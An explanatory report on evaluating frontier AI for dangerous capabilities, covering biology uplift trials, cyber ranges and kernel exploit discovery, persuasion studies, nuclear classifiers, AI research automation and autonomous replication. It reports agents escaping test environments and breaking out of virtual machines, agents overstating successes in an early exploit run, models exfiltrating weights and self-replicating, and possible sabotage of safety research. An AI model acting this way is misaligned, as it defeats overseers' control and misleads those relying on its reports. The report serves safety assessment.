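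About 90% of participants said they had little trouble getting information with both peaceful and dangerous uses, despite the models' safeguards. The models often did better alone than the novices using them did, so the novices were not making full use of the models' abilities.

### Why the results differ

A model can outscore experts on questions about practical virology and make novices four times as accurate, yet still not help those novices finish a laboratory workflow. A laboratory trial tests all the steps between a correct answer and a working result, which a benchmark of the model does not measure.

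Suppose an experiment goes wrong. The novice has a 50% chance of noticing, a 60% chance of describing the problem well enough for the model to diagnose it, and a 50% chance of carrying out good advice properly. If the model gives the right advice 60% of the time, the chance of fixing the problem is

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 9%.

If a better model gives the right advice 90% of the time, a 30-point improvement, the novice's chance of success rises by only 4.5 points, to 13.5%. These figures are invented, but they show how a large gain on a benchmark could lead to a very small one in the laboratory.

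The Scale AI study leaves out most of these obstacles. Its participants answered written problems in writing, so they could copy a good answer from the model. Laboratory work requires manual skill, which a person can't copy from a model. People in a laboratory also wait hours or days to find out whether a step worked, and by then they may have forgotten what they did differently. The Scale AI study is therefore better evidence of how much a model helps with planning, design and analysis, and the trial by Hong and colleagues of how much it helps with laboratory work.

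Some of the difference may come from how the two studies measured success. Accuracy over many questions can rise steadily as people get more help, but the completion rate for a whole workflow stays near zero until people get every part right, so it can miss partial progress. In the laboratory trial, people with models tended to get further through the tasks, including those they didn't complete.

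We can learn little about trained attackers from either study. A skilled biologist already notices problems and carries out instructions well, so the quality of the advice could matter more to that person than to a novice. If the person in the example above had a 90% chance of success at each human step, the better model would raise the chance of a fix from 44% to 66%. But a skilled biologist may also know the right answer without asking, and a trial with novices can't show which effect is larger.

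### What a trial with current models would add

The laboratory trial took place in the summer of 2025, and its results came out about half a year later. Since then the best scores on VCT have risen from the low forties, where o3 was, to about 61%. The higher scores don't show that the trial is out of date or that current models give novices real help at the bench, because the models of mid-2025 already did much better than experts on VCT and still made no clear difference to completion. But newer models may also be better at steps that a question set doesn't test, such as asking the novice what the sample looks like or spotting a mistake in a photograph. Nobody has published a laboratory trial of whether they are.

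The most useful design would have three groups, one with only the internet, one with a model from mid-2025 and one with a current model. Without the group using the older model, researchers who found an effect couldn't tell whether the model had improved or they had recruited more capable novices than in earlier studies.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend varying the conditions most likely to increase uplift, including training in how to use the model, better scaffolds and repeated practice. Training seems especially important because the novices in the Scale AI study did much worse than the models they were using. Researchers should also plan in advance to measure progress through each task as well as completion. That would make better use of the volunteers, but the trial would still need about 330 people in each group to have a 95% chance of detecting a difference like the one between 55.3%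 and 68.8%.

A trial like this would be expensive, and its models would again be old by the time the results appeared, but it would still be worth running. Developers now rely on benchmark scores to decide whether a model could help a novice make a weapon, and they have only one laboratory result to check those scores against. A second trial, with better models, would show whether laboratory results rise with benchmark scores.

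### Chemical weapons

Far less is public about chemistry. OpenAI gives biological and chemical risk a single rating, and it treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High for that combined risk. But in the GPT-6.2 card, the headings for the tests behind the High and Critical levels mention only biological capabilities. SecureBio's tests of that model were all in biology, as were the human trials described above.

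A few tests cover chemistry. *The WMDP Benchmark*, by Li and colleagues (2024), contains 408 multiple-choice questions on chemistry related to weapons, against 1,273 on biology. Google's 50 questions for experts were spread across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI reported that GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 49.6% on a test of medicinal chemistry, up from 28.9% for the previous version, but that test is about developing drugs. None of these tests measures how much more a model would help someone make a chemical weapon than a search engine would.

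One reason for the imbalance is that a disease can spread from person to person and a chemical can't, so the worst biological attack would probably do much more harm than the worst chemical one. Another is that detailed chemical tests are risky to publish. But developers could say more about their methods without revealing the tests' content. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, including what they test, how the testers ran them and how the results affected decisions. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed at the time. All three reports had gaps, particularly in their sample questions and their descriptions of the conditions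 under which the developers had tried to bring out the models' abilities.

A joint rating for biology and chemistry hides the lack of chemical tests. This does little harm for the most capable models, because a model that reaches High on its biology results gets stronger safeguards for chemistry too. It is a problem for models that stay below the threshold in biology. If a developer removed biological material from the training data but left the chemistry in, for example, the biology tests would give a low rating for both fields, although nobody had looked closely at chemistry.

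## Testing for cyberattack capability

Cyber tests can come much closer to the actual danger than biological ones, because testers can let a model attack a copy of a real computer network but can't let it help someone make a real weapon. Software can often check within seconds whether the model got in. However, agents in some tests have escaped the test environment and reached real systems.

Testers use four main kinds of test, listed here from easiest to hardest: questions about security, individual hacking puzzles, searches for flaws in real software, and attacks on whole simulated networks. They moved to the harder kinds largely because models began to pass the easier ones. Once every model gets full marks, testers can't use the scores to tell which model is the most dangerous.

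### Questions and puzzles

A multiple-choice test might show the model a piece of code and ask which of four flaws it contains. Such a test is quick and cheap to run, but a model that identifies the flaw may be unable to write an exploit (a program that takes advantage of it) or to stay on task for more than a few commands.

To test whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, testers give it a computer and a capture-the-flag challenge, a puzzle in which it must find hidden text. Wallace and colleagues used this kind of challenge with gpt-oss. Scoring is easy because the model either finds the text or doesn't.

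For a while these puzzles were hard enough to challenge the best models. In April 2026, UK AISI said that the best models two years earlier "could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks", according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says the success rate on apprentice-level tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025. In 2025 a model also completed its first expert-level task, which would require up to ten years of experience. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reported that OpenAI's scores on capture-the-flag challenges rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November.

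Even a perfect score on such puzzles does not establish that a model could attack real systems. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) criticised them as unrealistic and too simple, with little to represent defenders who watch for intruders. Each puzzle is also built to have a solution. A model that knows this can keep looking, while a real attacker may spend weeks on a system that has no usable flaw.

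In a competition held in April 2025, AI teams solved 19 of the 20 easy challenges and did about as well as 403 human teams on these one-step problems, but humans did far better on the final challenges, which had several steps. Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025) reported these figures from the organiser, Hack The Box, which sells cybersecurity training and was launching a product for testing AI agents at the time.

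### Flaws in real software

Testers can make the puzzles more realistic by using flaws that people have found in real programs. But descriptions of those flaws, and sometimes the exploits, end up in training data. OpenAI reported a score of 100% for GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench, a benchmark of this kind. The model scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The model may have remembered some of the older flaws, or the newer ones may be harder, but the two scores alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

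A flaw that nobody has reported can't be in the training data. Security specialists call such a flaw a zero-day because the software's makers have had no time to fix it. In May 2025 the researcher Sean Heelan used OpenAI's o3 to find one in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs on millions of servers. He had chosen about 12,000 lines of code for o3 to read. When he tested models on another flaw, one he already knew about, o3 found it in 8 of 100 runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in none, according to Beebom's *OpenAI’s o3 AI Found a Zero-Day Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel*.

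About a year and a half later, OpenAI searched the kernel on a very different scale using GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra that it released to selected customers on 5 November 2026. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within the limits researchers set. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) reports the results of each stage of the search.

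| What the agents did | Result |
|---|---|
| Picked out code that ordinary users can reach and that matters for security | About 7% of more than 40 million lines |
| Looked for possible flaws in that code | 2,308 in 12 hours |
| Tried to trigger each flaw on an isolated virtual machine | 1,724 reproduced in 30 hours |
| Wrote exploits for the most promising flaws, with standard protections switched on | 1,169 exploits that gave full control of the machine, and 291 demonstrations of information leaks |
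| Grouped the full-control exploits that used the same flaw | 948 distinct flaws |

The run cost $1,213,430, or about $1,280 for each of the 948 flaws. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reported that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had exploited 166 with the same scaffold. Most of the difference therefore probably comes from the model.

All 948 exploits turn an ordinary user's account into full control of the machine. An attacker would still have to get that account first, so the exploits cover one step of an attack. Business Today reports that 588 of the flaws were previously unknown. By the time OpenAI finished its analysis, Linux maintainers had patched 61 flaws and people were publicly discussing another 299, which would account for the other 360. Other people had evidently been finding these flaws too, which is good evidence that they are real.

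In an early run, the agents claimed 200 successes, but human reviewers found that 20 of the exploits had used a different unknown flaw from the one assigned. OpenAI then tightened the rules and added an independent check. Those 20 exploits still gave control of the machine, so they would have been useful to an attacker, but they count as errors when the test is whether a particular flaw is exploitable.

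TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* said that OpenAI's account of the search read like "guerilla marketing", but that nobody should ignore the results. OpenAI has a product to sell, and it has sensibly kept the exploits private, so outsiders can inspect only the fixes. OpenAI has sent the maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches, and Linus Torvalds, the kernel's creator, mentioned "various AI fixes" in a recent release, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel*.

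The findings in the Firefox browser have better outside support. OpenAI reported 81 previously unknown flaws, which Mozilla, Firefox's maker, rated as high severity. The model also found that 30 known flaws were more serious than people had thought. In *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026), Firefox engineer Brian Grinstead told Help Net Security that Mozilla had already used several generations of frontier models to make the browser safer. GPT-6 Cyber therefore found flaws that earlier models and a skilled team had missed. OpenAI gave Mozilla reproducible tests for these flaws, but the tests don't amount to 81 working attacks on people's browsers.

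GPT-6 Cyber also found two previously unknown flaws in engineering software at a mock power plant run by Dragos, an industrial security company. The software managed data for protective relays, which help control when circuit breakers cut the power. In other controlled tests, agents using GPT-6 Cyber and other OpenAI models combined flaws to break out of isolated virtual machines.

A benchmark with known answers can show how much a model missed, which a list of successes like these can't. In a test on websites whose source code the models couldn't see, GPT-6 Cyber found 40.3% of the flaws and GPT-6 Astra found 32%. A company that relied on GPT-6 Cyber to check its website would be left with about 60% of the flaws, but an attacker might need only one of the flaws the model found.

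### The Last Ones

A real intruder usually has to move from machine to machine, find passwords and work out where the valuable data is. UK AISI began by adapting public puzzles and then built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising or testing attacks. Ghanem said these could include several operating systems, realistic layouts and defensive software.

One of UK AISI's ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small company network. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3. The later version of Mythos also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

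The samples are too small to establish that the rise from three to six reflects a doubling of ability. If both versions had a success rate of 45%, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time.

Small differences in reliability also have a large effect on whether a model completes a long attack. A model with a 90% chance of passing each of 32 independent steps completes all of them only 3% of the time (0.9³²). It needs about 96.3% per step to finish 30% of the time, and about 98.4% to finish 60% of the time. A model can therefore seem to go from useless to dangerous on a range when its success rate at each step has risen by only a few percentage points. This is a reason to score the steps a model completes as well as full attacks.

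Mythos Preview might have done better with more than the 100 million tokens UK AISI allowed per attempt, because its performance was still improving at that limit. On the other hand, the network was an easy target, because it was weakly defended and its designers had planted a route to the goal. UK AISI concluded that the model could attack small, vulnerable company systems on its own once it had access to the network.

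### A network with no planted route

UK AISI then built harder ranges to test whether models could attack a properly defended network. The hardest is Zero Energy, which took five months to design, build and secure. SpecterOps, an American security company, helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government body that advises on computer security, helped review its design. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, describes an enterprise network "with no intentionally planted route to compromise".

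The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* describes three separate sections, one each for corporate work, management and research. Each has its own Active Directory forest, a Microsoft system that controls who can log in and what they can do. Administrators use a dedicated workstation for sensitive tasks, the machines sign or encrypt internal traffic, and security software on each computer looks for signs of attack.

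A model started on a separate machine connected to the network, with common security tools but no login details for the company's systems. It was told to take control of the research section, without hints, and proved success by recovering a stored form of the main administrator's password. UK AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards and kept the range off the internet. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that it also monitored the runs separately to keep them within bounds.

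| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An infrastructure problem stopped a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra early. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that UK AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

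The testers were also surprised that, when known methods failed, both Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools. UK AISI had not seen this on its earlier ranges, where a model could succeed by finding the attack route built into the range. UK AISI said the results supported OpenAI's view that both models had reached its Critical level for cybersecurity.

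### What twelve successes out of twelve support

Suppose GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network is p. The chance of 12 successes in 12 independent runs is then p¹². If p were 0.735, this would be

0.735¹² = 0.025, or 2.5%.

Lower success rates would make the observed result even less likely, so the usual 95% interval for p runs from about 74% to 100%. For GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes, the interval starts at about 72%. If the interrupted run would have failed, the model's record would be 11 of 12 and the interval would start at about 62%.

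The model is therefore very reliable on Zero Energy, though we can't say it never fails there. An attacker wouldn't need it to be perfect, because even at a 74% success rate and $168 per attempt, each success would cost about $230 on average.

The interval applies only to repeated attacks on the same network. UK AISI ran the model 12 times on one hardened network, so we can't infer from the result what share of other networks it could break into. To estimate that, testers would need to run the model on many different networks, even if only once or twice on each.

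Both Astra models also reached the maximum score, so their success rates don't distinguish them, but GPT-6.2 Astra was nearly three times as fast as the other and cost about 60% less.

### Where the test was easier than a real attack

UK AISI accidentally gave the models an advantage. A misconfigured router let them reach protected internal systems without first taking over the machines that should have blocked their way. In effect, they started partly inside the network, though without login details. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes UK AISI as calling this "a position of assumed compromise".

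This is a serious flaw, because getting in may be the hardest part of attacking a well-run company. The results are good evidence of what the models can do after the first break-in, but weak evidence that they could break in themselves. The head start doesn't fully explain the success, though, because GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had it too and failed every time. In the next version, UK AISI plans to isolate the network better and test models starting from both outside and inside it.

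The lack of human defenders may matter just as much. The security software worked automatically, but nobody watched its alerts, cut off suspicious machines or changed passwords. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours, long enough for a good security team to notice something. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on tasks that involved evading detection, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The new model had therefore barely improved at the ability that Zero Energy tested least.

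The simulation also lacked some technical protections. UK AISI turned off a group of Windows features that help protect passwords, because the features worked badly in the simulation. The software was also missing security updates from September 2026 onwards. Many real companies are further behind, so the missing updates are less unrealistic than they sound.

The models only had to take over an administrator's account. That would give a real intruder a great deal of power, but the test didn't require the models to find valuable research, steal it unnoticed or keep their access for months.

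The network was also unusual because it was small and entirely on the company's premises, while most organisations now use cloud services to manage logins and security. It isn't clear that this made the test easier overall, because real networks have forgotten old machines and employees who click on malicious links, both of which an attacker can exploit. Cloud systems can also be vulnerable. In a separate project, UK AISI found that a model could discover a five-step route to other users' data in a cloud system for less than £150. Its engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed the route.

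Overall, Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but could not successfully attack fully hardened ones, which seems to conflict with the Zero Energy result. Irregular and UK AISI may mean different things by "hardened", and the accidental head start could also explain some of the difference. On Irregular's single tasks in simulated network attacks, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94%. On Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra always succeeded and GPT-5.6 Sol always failed, as we would expect if small weaknesses add up over a long attack.

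### Why the models may be more capable than the result suggests

UK AISI treats the result as a minimum estimate of the models' ability. Better scaffolds, larger budgets or a person guiding the agent could improve performance, and UK AISI measured none of these. A skilled criminal, for example, might notice when the model was wasting time and redirect it. The models also had no internet access, so they couldn't look up documentation or download tools that a real attacker would have. Because they succeeded every time, the result doesn't show how much harder the network would have to be before they began to fail.

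Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He added that the test provides no evidence that a model could "evade a capable security operations team", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own, because many of these networks are less secure than Zero Energy.

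This reading seems right. The models had advantages that an attacker wouldn't have, but they faced better defences than many companies have. An attacker looking for any vulnerable company can try hundreds and ignore those that resist. Zero Energy tells us less about the chances of someone who wants to get into one well-defended company, because they can't move on to an easier target.

Zero Energy did not test the safeguards on the models' public versions, and open-weight models may soon make those safeguards less relevant. Haigh cited UK AISI's estimate that open-weight releases trail the frontier by four to six months, and expected them to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027. He advised organisations to treat risk assessments from 2025 or earlier as out of date, and to fix flaws in exposed systems within hours.

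### What real attackers do with models

The tests show what models can do, and their results are worth checking against what criminals actually use models for. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team studied 832 accounts the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It compared each account's activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. IT-Online published a summary.

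About two thirds of the accounts (560) used AI to prepare, for example by writing malicious software. Only 54, or 6.5%, used it to move around inside a network they had already entered, which is much of what UK AISI's ranges test. A developer that tested only on ranges would miss the most common misuse in the sample. Zero Energy also has no employees to deceive, so it can't measure how much a model helps with phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into giving up a password.

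However, misuse was shifting towards the skills that the ranges test. The use of AI to find accounts inside a compromised system rose by 8.9% over the period, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6%. Anthropic rated 33% of the attackers' accounts as medium risk or higher in the first six months and 56% in the second. Attackers may have become more dangerous as models improved, but Anthropic may also have got better at catching the serious ones.

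The study also gives testers a reason to use whole attacks rather than collections of puzzles. The least skilled attackers used about 16 different techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, so the number of techniques was a poor measure of how dangerous someone was. Anthropic found that the scaffold, the software built around a model, mattered more. The most dangerous attackers built scaffolds that let a model carry out one stage of an attack after another with little human help.

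A set of separate puzzles could test every technique used in a cyberattack and still miss a model's ability to combine them. For example, in an espionage operation that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025, a state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to try to break into targets around the world, with people making only a few key decisions. The group used 30 techniques, about as many as some medium-risk attackers, but Anthropic gave it the maximum risk score of 100.

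The 832 accounts are a skewed sample because they include only people Anthropic caught and whose activity it could study in detail. People who used open-weight models on their own computers don't appear, and neither do those who hid their purpose well. The study also ended before Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in April 2026, so it can't show whether criminals have used the abilities seen in the newest tests.

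## Persuasion, nuclear weapons, AI research and other risk domains

Testers can't copy an election or a nuclear weapons programme the way they can copy a company's network, so they need stand-in tasks. What a result means depends heavily on which tasks they choose.

### Persuasion

Persuasion is a concern because someone could use a model to spread disinformation, run scams or pressure particular people. Such campaigns used to need many workers, and a model could remove that limit. Evaluators usually test this risk indirectly by having the model try to change a volunteer's mind in a political conversation.

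*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people who are unusually good at persuasion. The team, mostly from UK AISI and the University of Oxford, released the preprint in June 2026. It covers four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants.

In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a model or a person without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The typical chat lasted 14 minutes. The table shows the shift in opinion compared with a chat about an unrelated topic.

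| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift they achieved | Models' lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters | Choice of issues, about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

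All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. Forty-three of them came back for about eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the model, read its instructions and saw what it would have said in their old conversations. Their results improved by one point, which is within the margin of error, and the models still led by 4.1 points.

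The models seem to have won by writing more. They wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Limiting the models to human length and speed eliminated their lead over the coached debaters and reduced the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants hardly noticed the difference in accuracy.

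A scammer whose model poses as a human may have to slow it to human typing speed, and it would then lose its advantage over experts. But the slowed model still matched coached debating champions, and a scammer could run thousands of copies at once.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £820,000 for the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the model raised the average donation by 21.3p and the canvassers by 6.6p, so the model was more than three times as effective. That ratio is less certain than the 14.7p difference, because the canvassers' true effect could be anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p.

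### From persuasion to manipulation

The participants had agreed to take part and earned about £12 an hour, whereas most people who get an unexpected political message ignore it. Suppose a campaign contacts 100,000 people and 2% of them talk for as long as the participants did. If each of those 2,000 people moves by 13 points, the average shift across everyone contacted is only 0.26 points.

The effects also faded. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also found no detectable effect on a new decision about donating. Someone trying to swing an election would therefore have to reach voters shortly before the vote or contact them repeatedly, but a scammer whose victim pays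 the same day doesn't need the effect to last.

In other ways the study could understate the danger. The researchers told the models to persuade people with information. A manipulator could have a model lie, pretend to be in love, or exploit someone's loneliness every day for months. Researchers can't ethically do this to people who haven't agreed, and people who have agreed know they are in a study. The study is therefore strong evidence that models argue better in text than experts do, but much weaker evidence about deceit.

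It also doesn't measure uplift in the sense used for weapons. The researchers compared models with people but had no group of people using a model, so the results don't show how much better a human scammer would do with one. Outsiders can't look for hints of this in most of the conversations either, because UK AISI doesn't share them. They often contain personal data, and someone could use them to train more persuasive models.

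### Nuclear and radiological weapons

The fear with nuclear weapons is that a model could help a state or group design one. Governments classify much of the necessary knowledge, whereas much of the biology that worries testers is in open journals. The physics doesn't go out of date, so a leaked design could stay useful for decades.

Secrecy makes it hard for a company to test its own model. Its staff don't know which questions matter most and can't tell whether an alarming answer is right. An official who corrected the answer would reveal a secret.

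Anthropic therefore turned to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. The agency began red teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 and later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. In November 2024, Firstpost noted that the company had disclosed no findings, and Anthropic's later account of the project doesn't reveal what the models could do either.

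After a year of testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that distinguish talk about building weapons from talk about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a level of secrecy that let Anthropic's staff read it, and they used it to build a classifier as a safeguard. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that the company was running the classifier on a limited share of conversations in August 2025.

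Because Anthropic couldn't share user conversations and the NNSA couldn't share secret information, they tested the classifier on invented prompts, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons*. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones and was correct on 96.2% of all prompts.

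These figures imply that nearly three quarters of the prompts were harmful, which leaves about 80 harmless ones if the total was close to 300. Even with no false alarms on those 80, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 3.7%. A rate that high would produce many false alarms on a public service, where almost everyone who mentions nuclear weapons has an innocent reason.

The classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about events in the Middle East, which Anthropic cleared using a second tool that reviews several flagged conversations together. More encouragingly, the classifier also flagged deliberately alarming prompts from Anthropic's own red teamers, who didn't know it was running.

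All of this work tests whether Anthropic can recognise a dangerous conversation, not how much Claude could help a nuclear weapons programme, which would also need plutonium or highly enriched uranium. A radiological weapon, which scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, takes far less knowledge to make, so a model's help probably matters less than access to the material.

### Why AI research counts as a danger

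Developers test whether a model can do AI research, which isn't directly harmful, because a model that speeds up AI development would bring forward every other dangerous capability and leave less time to prepare safeguards. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones still. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028 but admits it doesn't know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). OpenAI also worries that a model could corrupt the research that later safety decisions rely on.

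The stand-ins are pieces of a researcher's job that software can score. In December 2025 OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 on, among other things, MLE-Bench and PaperBench, in which a model enters machine learning competitions and reproduces published AI papers. Mowshowitz quotes the company's descriptions of the five tests it used for GPT-6.2:

- Internal Research Debugging gives the model the code and logs of failed OpenAI experiments and asks what went wrong.
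- KernelGen 1P asks for a small program that does a calculation faster than an existing one on an OpenAI chip, with the same output.
- NanoGPT measures how far the model can cut the time it takes to train a small language model to a set accuracy.
- PostTrainBench Lite gives the model a fixed amount of time and computing power to improve a language model on one task through further training.
- MLE-Bench Revised has the model build machine learning systems from competition data and ranks them against reference solutions.

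According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), OpenAI concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the company's High level for AI self-improvement but that GPT-6.2 Sol had not. None of the GPT-5.6 models had reached that level in July, and Astra was the first model at that level that OpenAI released publicly.

Mowshowitz singles out the NanoGPT result as a huge jump. He also wants OpenAI to explain why some other scores fell, and thinks the five tests are good enough only when combined with experience using the model inside the company. The two models scored very close together on OpenAI's index of general capability, even though only one was rated High, so a developer that looked only at general ability could have missed the difference.

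### From research tasks to faster research

A model can do very well on such tasks without speeding up research by much. Suppose writing code and running experiments take up 60% of a project, and agents make that part five times as fast. The project then takes

0.4 + 0.6 / 5 = 0.52

of the original time, so it goes about 1.9 times as fast. Even if agents did their part instantly, the whole project would be only 2.5 times as fast, because the other 40% would remain. OpenAI's own account names the tasks that are hard to automate as a possible brake on progress, along with a shortage of computing power.

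The company's records of how its researchers use agents show that by mid-August 2026 agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every eight hours of human labour, whereas in June they had done less than the humans. Help Net Security reported that agents still rarely did high-level planning. These figures measure only activity, though, and an agent can spend a workday on an experiment that produces no new knowledge.

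To test the planning itself, researchers from several universities and UK AISI gave agents the central questions of two papers submitted to a leading AI conference but not yet published. The agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 for each question. The papers' original authors reviewed the results and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that the agents could read the literature and run hundreds of experiments, but struggled to choose a promising hypothesis or abandon a bad one.

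Two papers are a very small sample, and reviewers who have already answered a question themselves may judge other answers harshly. Neither agent spent half its budget, and one stopped seven hours early, so better elicitation might have improved their results. The models are also older than GPT-6.2 Astra. Still, this seems the most useful design described here, because it tests the part of research that OpenAI's five tasks mostly leave out. Repeating it with each new model would show whether models are catching up in that part.

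### Autonomous replication

Autonomous replication means that a model obtains computing power and runs copies of itself there without human help. People might then be unable to switch it off. Testers can't safely let a model try this on the open internet, so UK AISI tests parts of the task, such as getting access to computers and keeping a copy running, in controlled environments.

UK AISI reported that success on these tests rose from under 5% to over 60% between 2023 and 2025, but cautioned that models would be unlikely to succeed under real conditions. One reason is that a model must complete every step, and a 60% chance at each of four independent steps gives only a 13% chance of completing all four. Real cloud companies also check identities and payments, and their staff can shut down a suspicious account.

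A proprietary model would first have to get its own parameters out of the developer's computers, an obstacle that open-weight models don't face. The component scores are therefore more informative about the risk from open-weight models. As these models catch up with the frontier, testers will need to run the complete chain of steps in a realistic simulation.

### Fraud, child safety and self-harm

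In some domains, the harm lies largely in the output itself. A sexual image of a child is harmful whatever the user does with it, and a message that encourages suicide can hurt the person reading it. Testers mainly need to know whether the model produces such material, so tests of rule-following suit these domains well. Measuring how much the model improves on a search engine makes little sense here.

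OpenAI scored GPT-5.2 on self-harm and mental health by checking whether the model's answers broke company policy. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the error rates don't represent ordinary use. By October 2026, its evaluations included separate tests for users under 18, as well as mental health conversations in which simulated users put pressure on the model (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, 2026).

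Child safety is harder to test because making child abuse images is a crime in many countries, even when the purpose is to test a model. So testers often have to rely on refusals and on classifiers. OpenAI has published a model card for its own classifier of such images.

Fraud belongs only partly in this group. Almost any model can write a convincing fake email, so it makes sense to test whether models refuse. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles requests to commit fraud more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol when it works as an agent. But the damage depends on whether a victim pays, so evaluators also need UK AISI's comparison with web search, which measures practical help.

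| Domain | Feared use | Stand-in task | Newest result | What the stand-in leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Disinformation, scams, pressure on individuals | Changing a volunteer's opinion or donation | Models beat elite debaters and professional canvassers | Deceit, long relationships, people who don't want to talk |
| Nuclear weapons | Help with designing a weapon | Recognising harmful invented prompts | 94.8% caught, no false alarms | What the model knows, and access to material |
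| AI research | Progress too fast for safeguards | Debugging, faster code, training small models | GPT-6.2 Astra rated High | Choosing what to study and when to give up |
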